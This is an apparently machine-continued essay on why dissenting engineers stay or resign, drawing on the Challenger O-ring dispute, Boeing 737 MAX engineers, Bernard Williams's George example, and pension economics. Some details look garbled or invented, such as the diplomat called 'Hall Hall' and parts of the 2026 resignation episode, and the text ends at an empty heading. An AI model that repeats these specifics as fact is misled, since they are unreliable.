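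As presidents of the two kinds alternate, the moderates leave, and the agency ends up with extremists waiting for their side to win and slackers who don't mind who wins. The president who provoked the departures hardly suffers, because the slackers carry out his orders, but a later president from the other party loses the people who would have worked hardest on new policies. The extremists also do little to check a hostile president while they wait, because he would reject any proposal they liked, so they make none.

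Part of this result follows from Cameron and de Figueiredo's assumptions. They assume that all the zealots in an agency want the same thing, so if one quits, the others would too, and only a slacker can replace her. They leave out wages, though they briefly discuss how to add them. They also assume that a person who quits has no further stake in policy, which is the opposite of Hirschman's view of public evils. This last assumption changes the extreme zealot's decision in the example, because more than half of her expected gain comes from policies that the friendly president would have produced without her. If she counted only the difference her own work would make, she would expect about 0.11 from staying and would quit.

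It is also unclear whether extremists in the real civil service wait, as predicted. Cameron and de Figueiredo cite research finding that departures rise after a change of party, especially among officials whose views differ most from the new president's. This seems to conflict with the prediction, although the officials who "differ most" may simply be everyone on the losing side.

The biggest difference from the engineers' situation is that nobody in the model can talk the president out of a decision. Boisjoly and Thompson tried to do that on the teleconference, and for part of the evening they succeeded. The model is closer to Boisjoly's state of mind the next morning, when he hoped for better decisions about later launches. Waiting for a new leader also makes more sense in a government, where elections come at fixed times, than in a company, where a bad manager may stay for decades.

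### Who takes the place of those who resign

In January 2026, at least six US federal prosecutors resigned over pressure to investigate Renee Good's widow instead of the immigration agent who had killed Good. The economist Alex Tabarrok admired their integrity but was uneasy about the result, arguing in Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection". The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy cover are often those most likely to claim, which leaves the insurer with the costliest customers. Similarly, an institution that drives out its most principled staff is left with the less principled ones.

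Suppose five of the twenty engineers in a department would refuse to approve an unsafe launch. Three of them resign in protest, and the company hires replacements from a profession in which one engineer in four would refuse. The expected number who would refuse falls from five to 2.75. If three engineers chosen at random had retired and been replaced in the same way, it would have stayed at five. The damage could be greater if the publicity deters principled applicants, or smaller if the embarrassed company seeks them out.

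Hirschman worried about organisations losing their most demanding critics, who may or may not be their most scrupulous members. Hall Hall was concerned about the scrupulous ones. She resigned as Brexit counsellor at the British embassy in Washington in December 2019, after 33 years as a diplomat, because she believed the government was asking her to tell half-truths. Before resigning, she asked herself whether she would merely be letting people with fewer scruples take her place.

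Tabarrok's post also makes the serious counterargument that staying changes people. Most would refuse to take part in one great betrayal, but after attending enough meetings, signing enough forms and letting enough remarks pass, they do things they would have rejected on their first day. If so, counting the principled staff who stay overestimates how many will still be willing to object when it matters. This change is hard to detect because people also drop objections for good reasons. Rocha, for example, stopped seeing a threat to Columbia after he talked to the analysts, and engineers should be able to change their minds on technical grounds.

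On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok suggests that people considering resignation ask themselves whether they will set their limits in advance and keep to them. Such limits would give the case for staying a stopping point it otherwise lacks. An engineer could decide in July, before she has a launch date and an impatient customer to think about, that she will leave if the company flies again below a certain temperature. Tabarrok also asks what someone could block, document or escalate by staying, and whether a change of direction is likely soon. He concluded that speaking up from inside was more useful than leaving in the circumstances of early 2026, though he noted that he had never faced the choice himself.

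A resignation may achieve something an internal objection can't. Resigning is a sacrifice, so outsiders can see that the person takes the matter seriously, and it is public, so everyone knows that everyone else has heard. Tabarrok's example is Elliot Richardson, the attorney general who resigned in 1973 rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. But Rubin told Hall Hall that people usually overestimate what their resignations will do. He expects someone who resigns to be a "One Day Wonder", with a few days of news coverage and perhaps an invitation to speak at a think tank, and he says that those who resigned over the invasion of Iraq "had no impact on the rush to war". That is probably true, but the doubters who stayed in government didn't stop the invasion either.

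### George the chemist and the value of clean hands

Quitting to avoid taking part in a harm can look self-regarding if the harm will continue anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams tests this idea in *Against Utilitarianism* with an imaginary chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George is in poor health, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects that he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that the job and the laboratory will remain even if George refuses. The job would then go to someone without his scruples, who would push the research along faster.

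This is the insider's argument applied to someone who has not yet taken the job. To a utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, it seems decisive, since George's family would be better off and the research would go more slowly if he took the job. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Williams objects that this reasoning depends on a strong doctrine of negative responsibility, under which George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent another chemist from doing as for what he does himself. Williams thinks the doctrine leaves out an idea that many people live by, that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

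Williams addresses the charge of squeamishness mainly through a harsher case. A traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, but if he refuses, a soldier will shoot them all. A critic may call refusing self-indulgent, because Jim's bad feelings weigh almost nothing beside nineteen lives. Williams replies that this treats Jim's revulsion as an unpleasant experience, like a headache, when to Jim it expresses a judgement that the act would be wrong. That judgement may be mistaken, but calling Jim squeamish doesn't show that it is.

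Williams's complaint, as Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains, was that utilitarians miss why choices like George's are hard. He was not claiming that George must turn the job down, or that utilitarians necessarily reach the wrong answer. The main criticism of Williams, according to the same teaching note, is that he offers people like George little guidance beyond consulting their commitments. A utilitarian will ask whether those commitments are worth having. George's plainly might be, but a person can also be deeply committed to a career or a company.

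George objects to the whole purpose of the laboratory. Boisjoly wanted the shuttle to fly but objected to one joint and, on the last night, to one launch. Integrity gives George a reason to refuse the job, but it gives an engineer in Boisjoly's position a reason to refuse a particular task, as McDonald did when he declined to sign the launch recommendation. The case for quitting assumes that people can avoid complicity only by leaving, but an engineer who can withhold a signature may avoid much of it without the losses that come with quitting.

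### Why staying does not reveal the motive

An illustrative calculation brings these considerations together. The earlier one, in which an engineer rated her working life in different jobs, left out the people on board. Let *L* be the weight that she gives to preventing an accident. Speaking up inside the company reduces the probability of the accident by *a*, and speaking up outside reduces it by *b*. Leaving gives her the relief of clean hands, *m*, while staying spares her the price of exit, *c*. She should leave if

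*bL* + *m* > *aL* + *c*.

Here *a* should include only what she adds beyond what her replacement would have done. Suppose *L* is 1,000, *a* is 3%, *b* is 1%, *m* is 10 and *c* is 40. Leaving is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and staying is worth 30 + 40 = 70, so she stays. The table shows what happens if she has no more influence inside than outside, or if leaving costs her nothing.

| The engineer's situation | *a* | *c* | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Choice |
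|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More influence inside, costly to leave | 3% | 40 | 20 | 70 | Stay |
| More influence inside, free to leave | 3% | 0 | 20 | 30 | Stay |
| No more influence inside, costly to leave | 1% | 40 | 20 | 50 | Stay |
| No more influence inside, free to leave | 1% | 0 | 20 | 10 | Leave |

A dissenting engineer may stay because she has more influence over the crew's safety from inside, or because she would lose too much by leaving. Either reason is enough, so an observer who sees only that she stayed can't tell which one kept her. If she has both reasons, she may not know herself, because she would naturally rather mention the one about the crew.

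The inequality also shows that Hirschman was right that growing danger gives people a reason to stay, but only if they have more influence inside than outside, meaning *a* is larger than *b*. If *L* rises to 5,000 in the first row, the advantage of speaking inside grows from 20 points to 100. But suppose she could achieve 3% outside and only 1% inside, with *m* and *c* at 10 and 40. She would stay when *L* is 1,000 and leave once it passed 1,500.

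Thomson's account suggests that insiders tend to overestimate *a*. If the engineer believes it is 3% when it is really 1%, and she would lose nothing by leaving, the mistake keeps her in a job that she should quit by her own standards. If she would lose 40 points by leaving, she would stay whatever the true figure was. She could then be wrong about her influence for years without it changing what she does, so she has little reason to check. In Thomson's public relations example, *a* may even have been negative, since the doubters helped to calm the war's critics. Rubin's opinion of resignations implies that people who leave also overestimate *b*. If both men are right, *a* and *b* are usually close to zero, and the choice depends on whether clean hands are worth what the engineer would lose by leaving.

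Nobody could estimate these numbers with confidence. Boisjoly's influence over Thiokol's managers would have been even harder to estimate than the risk from cold O-rings. Williams would also object to *m*. Setting it at 10 treats the engineer's sense that she must not take part as one more quantity to weigh against the others, which is the utilitarian view he was attacking. An engineer who thinks it would be wrong to sign doesn't need to work out *a* before refusing.

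An observer can learn more about an engineer's motive for staying from when she resigns than from the fact that she stayed. If she stays for as long as she sits in the launch reviews and resigns soon after her managers exclude her from them, she was probably staying for the influence. If she puts up with the exclusion and resigns in the month her pension vests, the money she would have lost by leaving earlier is the better explanation.

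## What the engineers said, and what field studies found, about professional identity

Boisjoly stopped working at Thiokol in July 1986, and the timing is some evidence that he had stayed for the influence. After the disaster he wanted to help redesign the booster joint. According to Boisjoly's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he realised in mid-April that Thiokol had been keeping him away from NASA and the main redesign work for about a month, while assuring him that he was important to it. Three months later he told the company he would not return, which is about when one would expect someone who had stayed for influence to leave. But he may have had other reasons. Some colleagues were ostracising him, and NPR's *Remembering Roger Boisjoly* describes severe headaches, depression and sleeplessness after the disaster. Thiokol also put him on sick leave, and he then received disability pay at 60%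 of his salary, which he could hardly have counted on if he had resigned in 1985.

The dates are consistent with several motives. The engineers who objected and carried on working gave four main reasons: they feared for their jobs, felt a duty to the programme, hoped to get the fault fixed, or believed managers had the right to decide. Several gave more than one.

### The manager's right to decide

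Boisjoly argued for deferring to managers when he testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident in early 1986. "I had my say," he told the commissioners, adding that he would never take away managers' right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. He had seen managers do this at many companies, so he saw "no point in me doing anything any further". He thought Thiokol's managers had made a very tough decision under a lot of pressure, although he disagreed with it.

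Respect for the managers' right to decide is mixed here with a feeling that arguing was useless. An engineer who respects that right stops even if one more attempt might succeed, while one who merely thinks nobody in the room is listening may try again with a different audience. Boisjoly had a different audience when the line to NASA reopened and Reinartz asked for other views. His silence then looks like deference, although in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, he says the reversal upset him so much that he does not remember the question.

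Ben Powers, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, was more explicit. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly quotes him as saying, "You don't override your chain of command." Powers had told his boss his position, and his boss, who was there, chose not to pursue it. Powers thought his boss did not owe him any reasons. Boisjoly quotes Powers with approval and says that every engineer who spoke out against the launch went through the normal chain of command.

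Rocha gave a similar explanation seventeen years later. In an unsent e-mail about Columbia, he cited the NASA posters that urged staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he had already raised the need for pictures and would defer to management's judgement about getting them. Within a few days, he had thought both that the refusal was close to irresponsible and that it was not his place to overturn it.

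McDonald also accepted the hierarchy, but he disagreed about which part of it should decide. When Ebeling telephoned him about the cold, McDonald asked Ebeling to involve the vice president of engineering because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". Mason and Lund later recalled the managers' private discussion as a calm review of the facts. They said that because the engineers and managers read those facts differently, the decision was a judgement call and therefore belonged to management. On that view, engineers would have the final say only where the data left no room for doubt.

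David Marks, a civil engineering professor who appeared with Boisjoly at MIT, pointed out that engineers often want the challenge of redesigning something that already works, and that their managers are sometimes right to refuse. A company would struggle to finish its rockets if every overruled engineer went to the customer or resigned. But an engineer who has learned to accept being overruled on an unnecessary redesign may also give in when the disagreement is about whether a seal will hold.

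### Fear for the job

Boisjoly noticed the threat to his job during the managers' private discussion. In *Engineering Ethics*, a talk he gave at MIT a few years after the disaster, he recalled discussing with Thompson the looks the general manager had given them. They decided these were the looks people get just before losing their jobs. He said he fell silent because there was no way to break into the managers' conversation, and did not cite the threat to his job as a reason. He said he first grasped the risk to his career the night before he testified to the Commission. He wrote in his notebook that he hoped and prayed his testimony would not ruin his career, his way of life and his family.

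Fear had more effect on how the engineers spoke to outsiders. Three weeks after the disaster, Boisjoly and Ebeling each described the teleconference to NPR reporters on condition of anonymity. They feared for their jobs, according to The Public's Radio, and Thiokol had ordered them not to talk publicly.

Fear seems to have kept people quiet inside Boeing as well. Mark Rabin, who worked in a flight test group that supported the 737 MAX, told Bloomberg Businessweek that years of "constant, grinding layoffs" had made people careful about what they said. Boeing laid him off in 2015, after 17 years. Adam Dickson, who managed fuel systems engineers on the MAX, told Fortune (2019) that many workers were scared to raise problems that could affect business goals, and that nobody wanted to be the first to say an aircraft would miss its first flight. Ewbank's colleagues told him much the same.

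Fear of dismissal is a poor explanation for why engineers objected, though it explains silence well. An engineer who mainly wanted to keep her job would not have written Boisjoly's memos. Fear could still explain why someone objected up to a certain point and went no further. In his MIT talk, Boisjoly said there was "little danger of serious retribution" as long as managers could use an engineer's expertise and still control the agenda. He believed he had crossed the line by testifying, not by arguing on the night before the launch. If other engineers saw it that way, they could argue inside the company fairly safely, and had to choose between speaking and keeping their jobs only when they considered going outside it.

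### Duty to the programme and hope of a repair

Boisjoly told his MIT audience that he had been "a more loyal employee" than colleagues who turned their backs and said nothing. He thought engineers owe their company the chance to correct a problem before they take it outside the company, so they should raise it aloud first and then in writing. He recommended Hirschman's book and used the word "loyalty" in two senses: he was proud of his own loyalty, but he warned students against choosing loyalty "to preserve your status quo", by which he seems to have meant going along quietly. Hirschman's loyal member is closer to how Boisjoly described himself.

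One of his decisions before the disaster supports what he said about duty. Thiokol promoted him to a managerial post on the booster casings, but after 13 months he gave it up to become a technical specialist, which lowered the maximum salary he could reach. By his dates, he made the move around the beginning of 1985. He thought he could help the programme most as a specialist, and he disliked how the company managed people. His colleagues were shocked. He had left a job he found unsatisfying, but he stayed at Thiokol.

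Boisjoly had also seen escalation work. On an earlier missile programme at another company, he found a badly loaded bolt that could have destroyed a nose cone, and the project manager refused to fix it for fear of delaying the launch. Boisjoly did not threaten to quit, but he did threaten to go to the customer by telephoning the Air Force colonel himself. The manager then made the call, a local machine shop did the work over the weekend, and the launch went ahead on time. Boisjoly told the MIT audience that over Challenger he simply continued to do what he had always done.

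In October 1985 Boisjoly evidently still hoped for a repair. His *Pre-Disaster Background* reproduces an activity report in which he complained that purchase orders for the seal task force passed through six to eight people, and that the laboratory had waited weeks for a piece of test equipment. Team members had asked for specialists in manufacturing, quality and safety and for four to six technicians, but Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the boosters, told them to "nurse" each task through the system instead. Boisjoly wrote that he resented working weekends on jobs that could have been done during the week. He was plainly fed up, but he was asking for staff and equipment, and nothing in the report suggests he would leave if he didn't get them. Because he wrote it before the disaster, it is better evidence of his motives than anything he said afterwards.

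McDonald had a similar interest in the repair. Thiokol demoted him after he spoke up at the Commission's hearings, but relented when members of Congress threatened its future contracts, and he then led the redesign of the joints. Thirty years later he told NPR that this work was "the best therapy in the world". The role explains well why he stayed after the disaster, though he could not have foreseen it beforehand.

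Ebeling and Russell spoke more about regret than about their reasons for staying. Ebeling, at 89, said that putting him on the call was one of God's mistakes, and that God had "picked a loser". Russell has been telling NASA managers since April 2025 that people under pressure to launch find it hard to say they are not ready. Neither man defended what he did that night as correct professional conduct. They would have had less to feel guilty about if both had fully believed that an engineer's duty ends when managers decide.

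*Boeing whistleblower* (Gates, Miletich and Kamb, 2019) describes how Boeing engineers kept pressing for a safety feature called synthetic airspeed after managers had turned it down. It would have calculated the aircraft's speed indirectly from several sensors and compared the result with the direct measurement, so that the flight computers could reject bad data. Managers rejected it twice because of its cost and the possible need for more pilot training, and the 737 MAX's chief project engineer then rejected it a third time. "We still tried," said Rick Ludtke, a cockpit engineer who worked on the proposal. He believed the aircraft needed improving and remembered earlier programmes whose leaders had wanted all the latest safety ideas.

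Ray Craig, the MAX's chief pilot until he retired in 2015, told the same reporters that "safety was paramount" and that Boeing took care of anything its staff thought was a safety issue. He added that such decisions are not always black and white, and he did not remember synthetic airspeed being ready to install. If Craig is right, Ludtke and his colleagues lost an ordinary design argument, and it is not strange that they went back to work. Nobody had yet identified MCAS as a danger, and its original design was milder than the version that crashed two aircraft. The engineers may well have felt that they were improving an aircraft that was already safe.

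Boeing laid Ludtke off just after the MAX was certified in 2017, so his later bitterness about the company should be discounted somewhat. But he was not hostile on every point. When messages by Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, caused a scandal in 2019, Ludtke told reporters that they were "no smoking gun" (Claims Journal, 2019).

### Whether anyone considered resigning

Boisjoly, McDonald, Ebeling, Russell, Powers and Rocha never say in these statements that they considered resigning before the disaster. Boisjoly comes closest. He told the MIT audience that during his career he had been willing to leave when he reached an impasse, so he did not think that professional duty forbade it. He also advised students that if managers reject both their spoken warnings and a joint paper with colleagues, the choice between exit, voice and loyalty is a personal one.

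The engineers may have considered resigning without mentioning it. The Commission mostly asked who knew what before the launch, and a witness had no reason to volunteer that he had once looked at job advertisements. Teachers of engineering ethics have also left out the option of resigning. The Online Ethics Center turned Boisjoly's story into a series of exercises in which students consider what he could do next. The exercise about the night before the launch discusses warning the astronauts, rallying colleagues and writing to more senior executives. *Frustration with Lack of Management Support*, which covers the autumn of 1985, discusses warning the astronauts or the government. Neither exercise mentions resigning.

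Apart from the people who left, Boeing's internal messages contain one possible exception. In March 2018, an employee wrote to a colleague, "Not sure if I will be returning in April given this". The employee would not lie to the FAA and would "leave that to people who have no integrity", according to TechYes. It is unclear whether the employee meant leaving Boeing or a particular assignment. The message was private and sent seven months before the first crash, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. The employee was also describing scrupulous staff being replaced by less scrupulous ones, apparently without worrying about it.

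In another exchange, which Portside quotes, Forkner wrote that keeping pilot training to a minimum was "the box we're painted into". He called this a bad excuse but said it was what he was "being pressured into complying with". He did not refuse or mention leaving. These were casual chats, and Fortune (2020) reports that the FAA found no safety risks in the released messages beyond those already under review. The messages are better evidence of how employees felt about the work than of how dangerous they thought the aircraft was.

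### How the accounts changed

Boisjoly's opinion of the managers hardened over the years. In 1986 he told the Commission that they had made a tough decision that was theirs to make. In his 1987 essay on the teleconference, he called their private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum" that resulted from intimidation by a customer. After Columbia was lost in 2003, he thought that some NASA officials should face manslaughter charges and that the government should abolish the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012).

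He also came to remember being more afraid of the joint. He told the Commission that tests of the seals' behavior in the first fraction of a second had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions, meaning those within NASA's experience. Later, at MIT, he said that after the summer of 1985 he had been afraid to launch at all. His July 1985 memo partly supports the later account, since it warned of losing a flight without mentioning cold weather. But it asked for a dedicated repair team, not for Thiokol to stop flying. An engineer who thinks the next warm launch will probably be fine has much less reason to resign than one who fears every launch.

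Boisjoly's early statement about managers' rights is more believable in one respect, because it does not support the angrier case he made later, when he was also suing Thiokol and NASA. But in February 1986 he still worked for Thiokol and hoped to work on the redesign. The company's lawyers had advised its witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing. Boisjoly ignored that advice, but he may still have chosen respectful words about the men he worked for.

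McDonald's record is similarly complicated. In testimony later read back to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Rogers asked him whether he had recommended against launching and never changed his mind. McDonald replied, "We did change our mind afterwards." He may have been speaking for the company, which had changed its position. Mulloy and Hardy also remembered him asking Kilminster, just before the managers' private discussion, to consider Hardy's point that the second O-ring was in a position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching, but he and Mulloy had both approved the launch and had their own reasons to remember it that way.

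Even the number of active dissenters is uncertain. The NPR report carried by The Public's Radio describes Russell, Ebeling, Boisjoly and another engineer as insisting that a launch was too risky. Boisjoly wrote that only he and Thompson kept up the argument, that Russell and Ebeling said a few sentences, and that nobody else spoke for or against. He dismissed the silent ones as "non-entities". Some of the people who later explained why they deferred may therefore have objected less in the first place than the story suggests.

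### What Diane Vaughan found

The sociologist Diane Vaughan relied heavily on documents that engineers and managers had written before the disaster, which avoids some of these problems. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is best known for the idea of the normalisation of deviance. The first time hot gas damaged an O-ring, the design did not allow for it. The shuttle came back safely, and the engineers studied the damage and found reasons to accept it. The next instance seemed less alarming because it resembled damage they had already accepted. As The Public's Radio summarises the argument, flights continued because the known risk had not yet caused a disaster.

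Boisjoly took part in this process. After finding the black grease in January 1985, he presented his evidence at a series of flight reviews. NASA managers insisted on softening his conclusion about the cold for the higher boards. According to the final chart, which he reproduces in *Pre-Disaster Background*, low temperature had made a leak more likely and the next flight might behave the same way, but this was "acceptable". In October, NASA sent word that he was not to tell a conference of about 130 technical experts how urgent the problem was. He complied and asked for help improving the joint, but got none.

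Vaughan concluded that both managers and engineers had largely followed the rules, although she had initially suspected that managers broke them to keep to a schedule. In NASA's working culture, people were expected to support technical claims with numerical evidence, treat cost and schedule as legitimate parts of engineering, and raise concerns through the proper levels. Under those rules, an engineer who had presented his data to the right people and lost the argument had behaved correctly, and accepting the decision rather than quitting was part of doing the job well.

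The demand for numbers explains part of the engineers' retreat, because they had been trained to distrust claims without data and found it hard to insist on one themselves. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but on the night before the launch the company was trying to prove that they would fail. He did not notice the reversal until several days later. Russell now says that the engineers could show a higher risk but had no way to prove that the seals would fail.

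NASA's managers followed the chain of command just as closely. Reinartz accepted that the decision not to take the matter to the next level was his. Mulloy said it was an issue for his own level and had been resolved. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall centre, heard about Thiokol's concern but did not mention it to Aldrich, explaining to the Commission that this "is not the reporting channel". People on both sides described the same rule, which supports Vaughan's argument. But the rule was also convenient for anyone who had to explain to investigators why he had not done more.

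Vaughan's documents are biased because engineers write memos about seals and test equipment, not about their mortgages or their fear of the general manager. A historian working from those memos will find professional norms more easily than private worries. Vaughan also used interviews, some conducted by investigators after the disaster and some her own, which are open to the same hindsight as the testimony. She set out to explain how NASA came to launch Challenger, not why engineers kept their jobs. Her finding explains the engineers' conduct the night before the launch well, but it explains less about why someone who had worried about the joint for a year did not look for other work.

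Professional identity could still have kept the engineers in their jobs indirectly, by removing a reason to leave. An engineer who believes that the decision belongs to her manager can object, be overruled and still have a fairly clear conscience. In the earlier calculation, she would then gain almost no relief from leaving, because she would already think her hands were clean. She would stay even if she had very little to lose by leaving. Ebeling's thirty years of guilt suggest that engineers did not always keep this belief after a disaster.

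### Loyalty to the employer and loyalty to the craft

Studies of ordinary engineering firms suggest that the habit of deferring is not unique to NASA. In *The Social Production of Technical Work* (1986), the sociologist Peter Whalley described engineers at two British companies as trusted workers. An employer cannot check every technical judgement, so it gives engineers freedom and good prospects, and in return expects them to use that freedom for the company's purposes. Such people would naturally complain as insiders. Whalley was not studying safety disputes, though, and such trust presumably weakens when engineers stop believing that the company shares their standards.

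Something similar happened at Boeing after it bought McDonnell Douglas in the 1990s. KUOW reported that workers told the researcher Leon Grunberg they were struggling with the new focus on cutting costs. David Sutton, a retired engineer, told him the company had not had enough time for due diligence. In 2000, Boeing's finance chief said people should not get "overly focused on the box", meaning the aircraft itself. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the box was everything to the engineers, and they saw this as heresy.

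That year Boeing's engineers went on strike for 40 days and almost stopped aircraft production. The dispute was formally about pay and benefits, but workers described it as a referendum on management. It resembled the boycott in Hirschman's theory, since the engineers withdrew their work together and then came back. It also suggests that engineers can stay attached to their craft and colleagues while losing faith in the people who run the company. Such engineers have a reason to stay and fight that has little to do with respect for their managers' right to decide. However, Grunberg's interviews and the strike concern morale and money more than safety. By the time of the MAX crisis, KUOW found the workforce largely silent, with union members often saying they could not share their concerns.

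### What professional codes ask of an engineer who is overruled

Codes of ethics differ on how far engineers should go when managers reject their advice. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics had a rule, which Boisjoly quotes in *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, that members should tell an employer or client what adverse consequences to expect "if his judgment is overruled". Boisjoly and Thompson had done this by the time the managers voted, so this rule alone did not require them to go further.

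The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers goes further, requiring an engineer who is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property to notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". At the teleconference, this would have meant telling NASA, the client, that Thiokol's engineers still disagreed after their managers had changed the recommendation. Russell wishes he had done this. The engineers' silence when the line reopened is hard to reconcile with the code, though it may have been normal in their workplace.

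The same code also describes a limited form of exit. If an employer insists that an engineer complete or sign plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer should notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project, but the code does not require resigning from the company. McDonald's refusal to sign was close to this, although he kept arguing about the launch. Adolph Ackerman, an engineer whose 1967 article Boisjoly admired, also emphasized speaking up. He wanted engineers to use normal administrative channels first and then "whatever avenues we can find".

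Few aerospace engineers were formally bound by such a code, because the industry did not require them to have a professional licence. Boisjoly did not have one in 1986. He later took the examinations and told the MIT students that a licence might have led him to go further and threaten Thiokol's managers with his code of ethics. But Boisjoly says that his own boss, a registered professional engineer who had endorsed the July 1985 memo, never spoke in the meetings before the launch.

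## Pensions, specialised skills and company towns

Professional norms help explain why engineers accepted decisions they disliked, but some people stay in a job mainly because leaving would be expensive. When Boisjoly joined Thiokol in July 1980, he planned to stay until he retired. He had moved to a remote part of northern Utah where, he told an audience at MIT, "if you didn't work for Thiokol in engineering, you didn't work at all".

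Staying in a job was also normal. Allen, Clark and McDermed (1991), in *Pensions, Bonding, and Lifetime Jobs*, estimated that about 66% of American workers who had at least a year's service in 1979 with an employer that offered a pension were still there in 1983. At that rate, about 5% would leave in any six months, whether they quit, retired or lost their jobs. If a dozen engineers were no more attached to their jobs than these workers, there would be a slightly better than even chance that none of them left in the six months between Boisjoly's memo and the Challenger launch.

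### How a final-salary pension makes leaving expensive

A defined-benefit pension typically pays a fixed percentage of final salary for each year of service. Allen and his colleagues give the example of a worker who earns $20,000 after twenty years and $40,000 after forty, in a plan that pays 1.5% per year of service. If he stays with one employer for all forty years, he retires on 0.015 × 40 × $40,000 = $24,000 a year. If he moves after twenty years to a firm with the same pay and an identical plan, he gets $18,000, because his first employer bases its half of the pension on the $20,000 he was earning when he left.

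In general, the annual loss is *AS*(*Y*ᵣ − *Y*), where *A* is the plan's percentage, *S* is years of service so far, *Y* is salary now and *Y*ᵣ is salary at retirement. People in mid-career lose the most by leaving. A new recruit loses nothing because *S* is zero, and someone about to retire loses nothing because their salary has stopped rising.

Boeing's plan for its engineers shows how large the loss can be. *The impact of increasing segment rates on the BCERP lump sum benefits* (Kempf) gives figures from 2018 for members of the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), the union for Boeing's engineers. An engineer aged 60 with a salary of $164,000 and 31 years' service could expect a pension of about $5,300 a month, or 1.25% of salary per year of service.

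Suppose this engineer joined at 29 and gets a 3% raise every year, so she earns about $122,000 at 50. If she stays until she is 60, her pension is about $63,500 a year. If she leaves at 50, it is 0.0125 × 21 × $122,000, or about $32,000. She loses $20,500 a year because she has ten fewer years of service, and another $11,000 because Boeing calculates the pension for her first 21 years using her salary at 50 instead of at 60. She could make up the $20,500 at a company with the same plan, but not the $11,000.

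Kempf's figures imply that Boeing would exchange a pension at 60 for a lump sum of about 16 times the annual amount. The lost $11,000 a year is worth about $176,000 at 60. Discounted at 4% a year, that is $119,000 at 50, or nearly a year's salary. A new job that paid about 10% more would make up for the loss over ten years, before tax. If the new employer offered no pension or retirement savings, she would lose the whole $31,500 a year, worth about $500,000 at 60.

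The last years before retirement add the most to an engineer's pension because her salary is at its highest, each raise applies to more years of past service, and she is closer to collecting the money.

| Year of work | Salary at the end | Added to annual pension | Value at the time | Share of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 39 to 40 | $90,800 | $1,470 | $10,700 | 12% |
| Age 49 to 50 | $122,000 | $2,410 | $26,100 | 21% |
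| Age 59 to 60 | $164,000 | $3,840 | $61,500 | 37% |

But a 59-year-old has only one of these valuable years left to lose. In this example, the loss from moving to a company with an identical plan peaks at about age 50 and then shrinks. An engineer close to retirement has a strong reason to stay a little longer, but she can soon leave without losing much.

Plan rules can also make benefits jump at particular ages. In a guide for staff represented by SPEEA, Boeing (2023) explains that employees hired before 2007 qualify for retiree medical coverage only if they are at least 55 and have ten years' service when they leave. Someone who resigns at 54 doesn't become eligible when their pension starts. Boeing also offers better terms to people it lays off than to people who resign. Those laid off may receive a week's pay for each year of service, up to 26 weeks. If they are between 49 and 55 and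 have ten years' service, they can start their pensions at 55 on early-retirement terms, whereas those who resign face a separate set of reductions. An unhappy engineer of 52 who expects layoffs therefore has a reason to wait to be laid off instead of resigning.

### Do pensions hold people, or attract those who would stay anyway?

Workers with pensions change jobs less often. Allen and his colleagues found that in 1979 workers whose employers offered a pension had been in their jobs for an average of 8.3 years, compared with 4.0 for other workers. In a survey that followed people from 1975 to 1982, those with pensions were 15 percentage points less likely to leave their jobs for any reason and 9 points less likely to quit. The evidence is less consistent for quitting than for leaving in general. Of six estimates in four other studies, three showed no relationship between pensions and quitting.

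The difference has two main explanations. A pension may keep people in their jobs by making it expensive to leave, or it may attract people who like to stay in one place and would have stayed anyway. *Employee Mobility and Employer-Provided Retirement Plans* calls these the incentive effect and the selection effect. If the incentive effect dominates, an engineer who objected to a booster joint might have quit under a different pension, but if selection dominates, changing her pension would have made little difference to her decision.

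Allen and his colleagues tried to separate the two with a statistical model that estimated who takes a job with a pension and who leaves it. They concluded that the pension wealth workers would lose by leaving was the main reason for lower turnover, though selection and higher pay also mattered. But the difference in turnover was largest among people with eight years' service or less, and almost vanished among those with 24 to 28 years, who were starting to retire. If pensions worked only by making it expensive to leave, the difference would have been largest in mid-career.

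*Why Do Pensions Reduce Mobility?*, an earlier paper by the same economists, is stronger evidence against the idea that pensions stop people from quitting. It found that large pension losses were associated mainly with fewer layoffs, not fewer quits. This makes sense if workers accept lower pay in return for a pension they expect to collect decades later. An employer that dismissed them in mid-career would save money but damage its reputation among future recruits. A pension might then do more to protect an engineer from being laid off than to keep her from quitting, although the repeated layoffs Rabin described suggest that Boeing's engineers did not feel very protected.

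A study of teachers in Washington State supports the same conclusion. Dan Goldhaber, Cyrus Grout and Kristian Holden compared teachers hired just before and just after the state introduced a hybrid plan, which combined a smaller traditional pension with a savings account. According to the John Locke Foundation (2017), turnover in the first 17 years of service did not differ consistently between the two groups. New teachers who could choose between the plans also quit at similar rates whichever they chose, which is also evidence against a strong selection effect. But the hybrid still included a traditional pension, and a teacher can change schools without leaving the state's retirement system, whereas a Boeing engineer who moved to Airbus could not stay in Boeing's plan.

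Pensions probably reduce quitting somewhat, but by less than the difference in quit rates between workers with and without them. None of these studies included people who wanted to leave because they thought their product was dangerous. Such people might care less about the money than ordinary job-changers.

### Vesting at Thiokol in 1986

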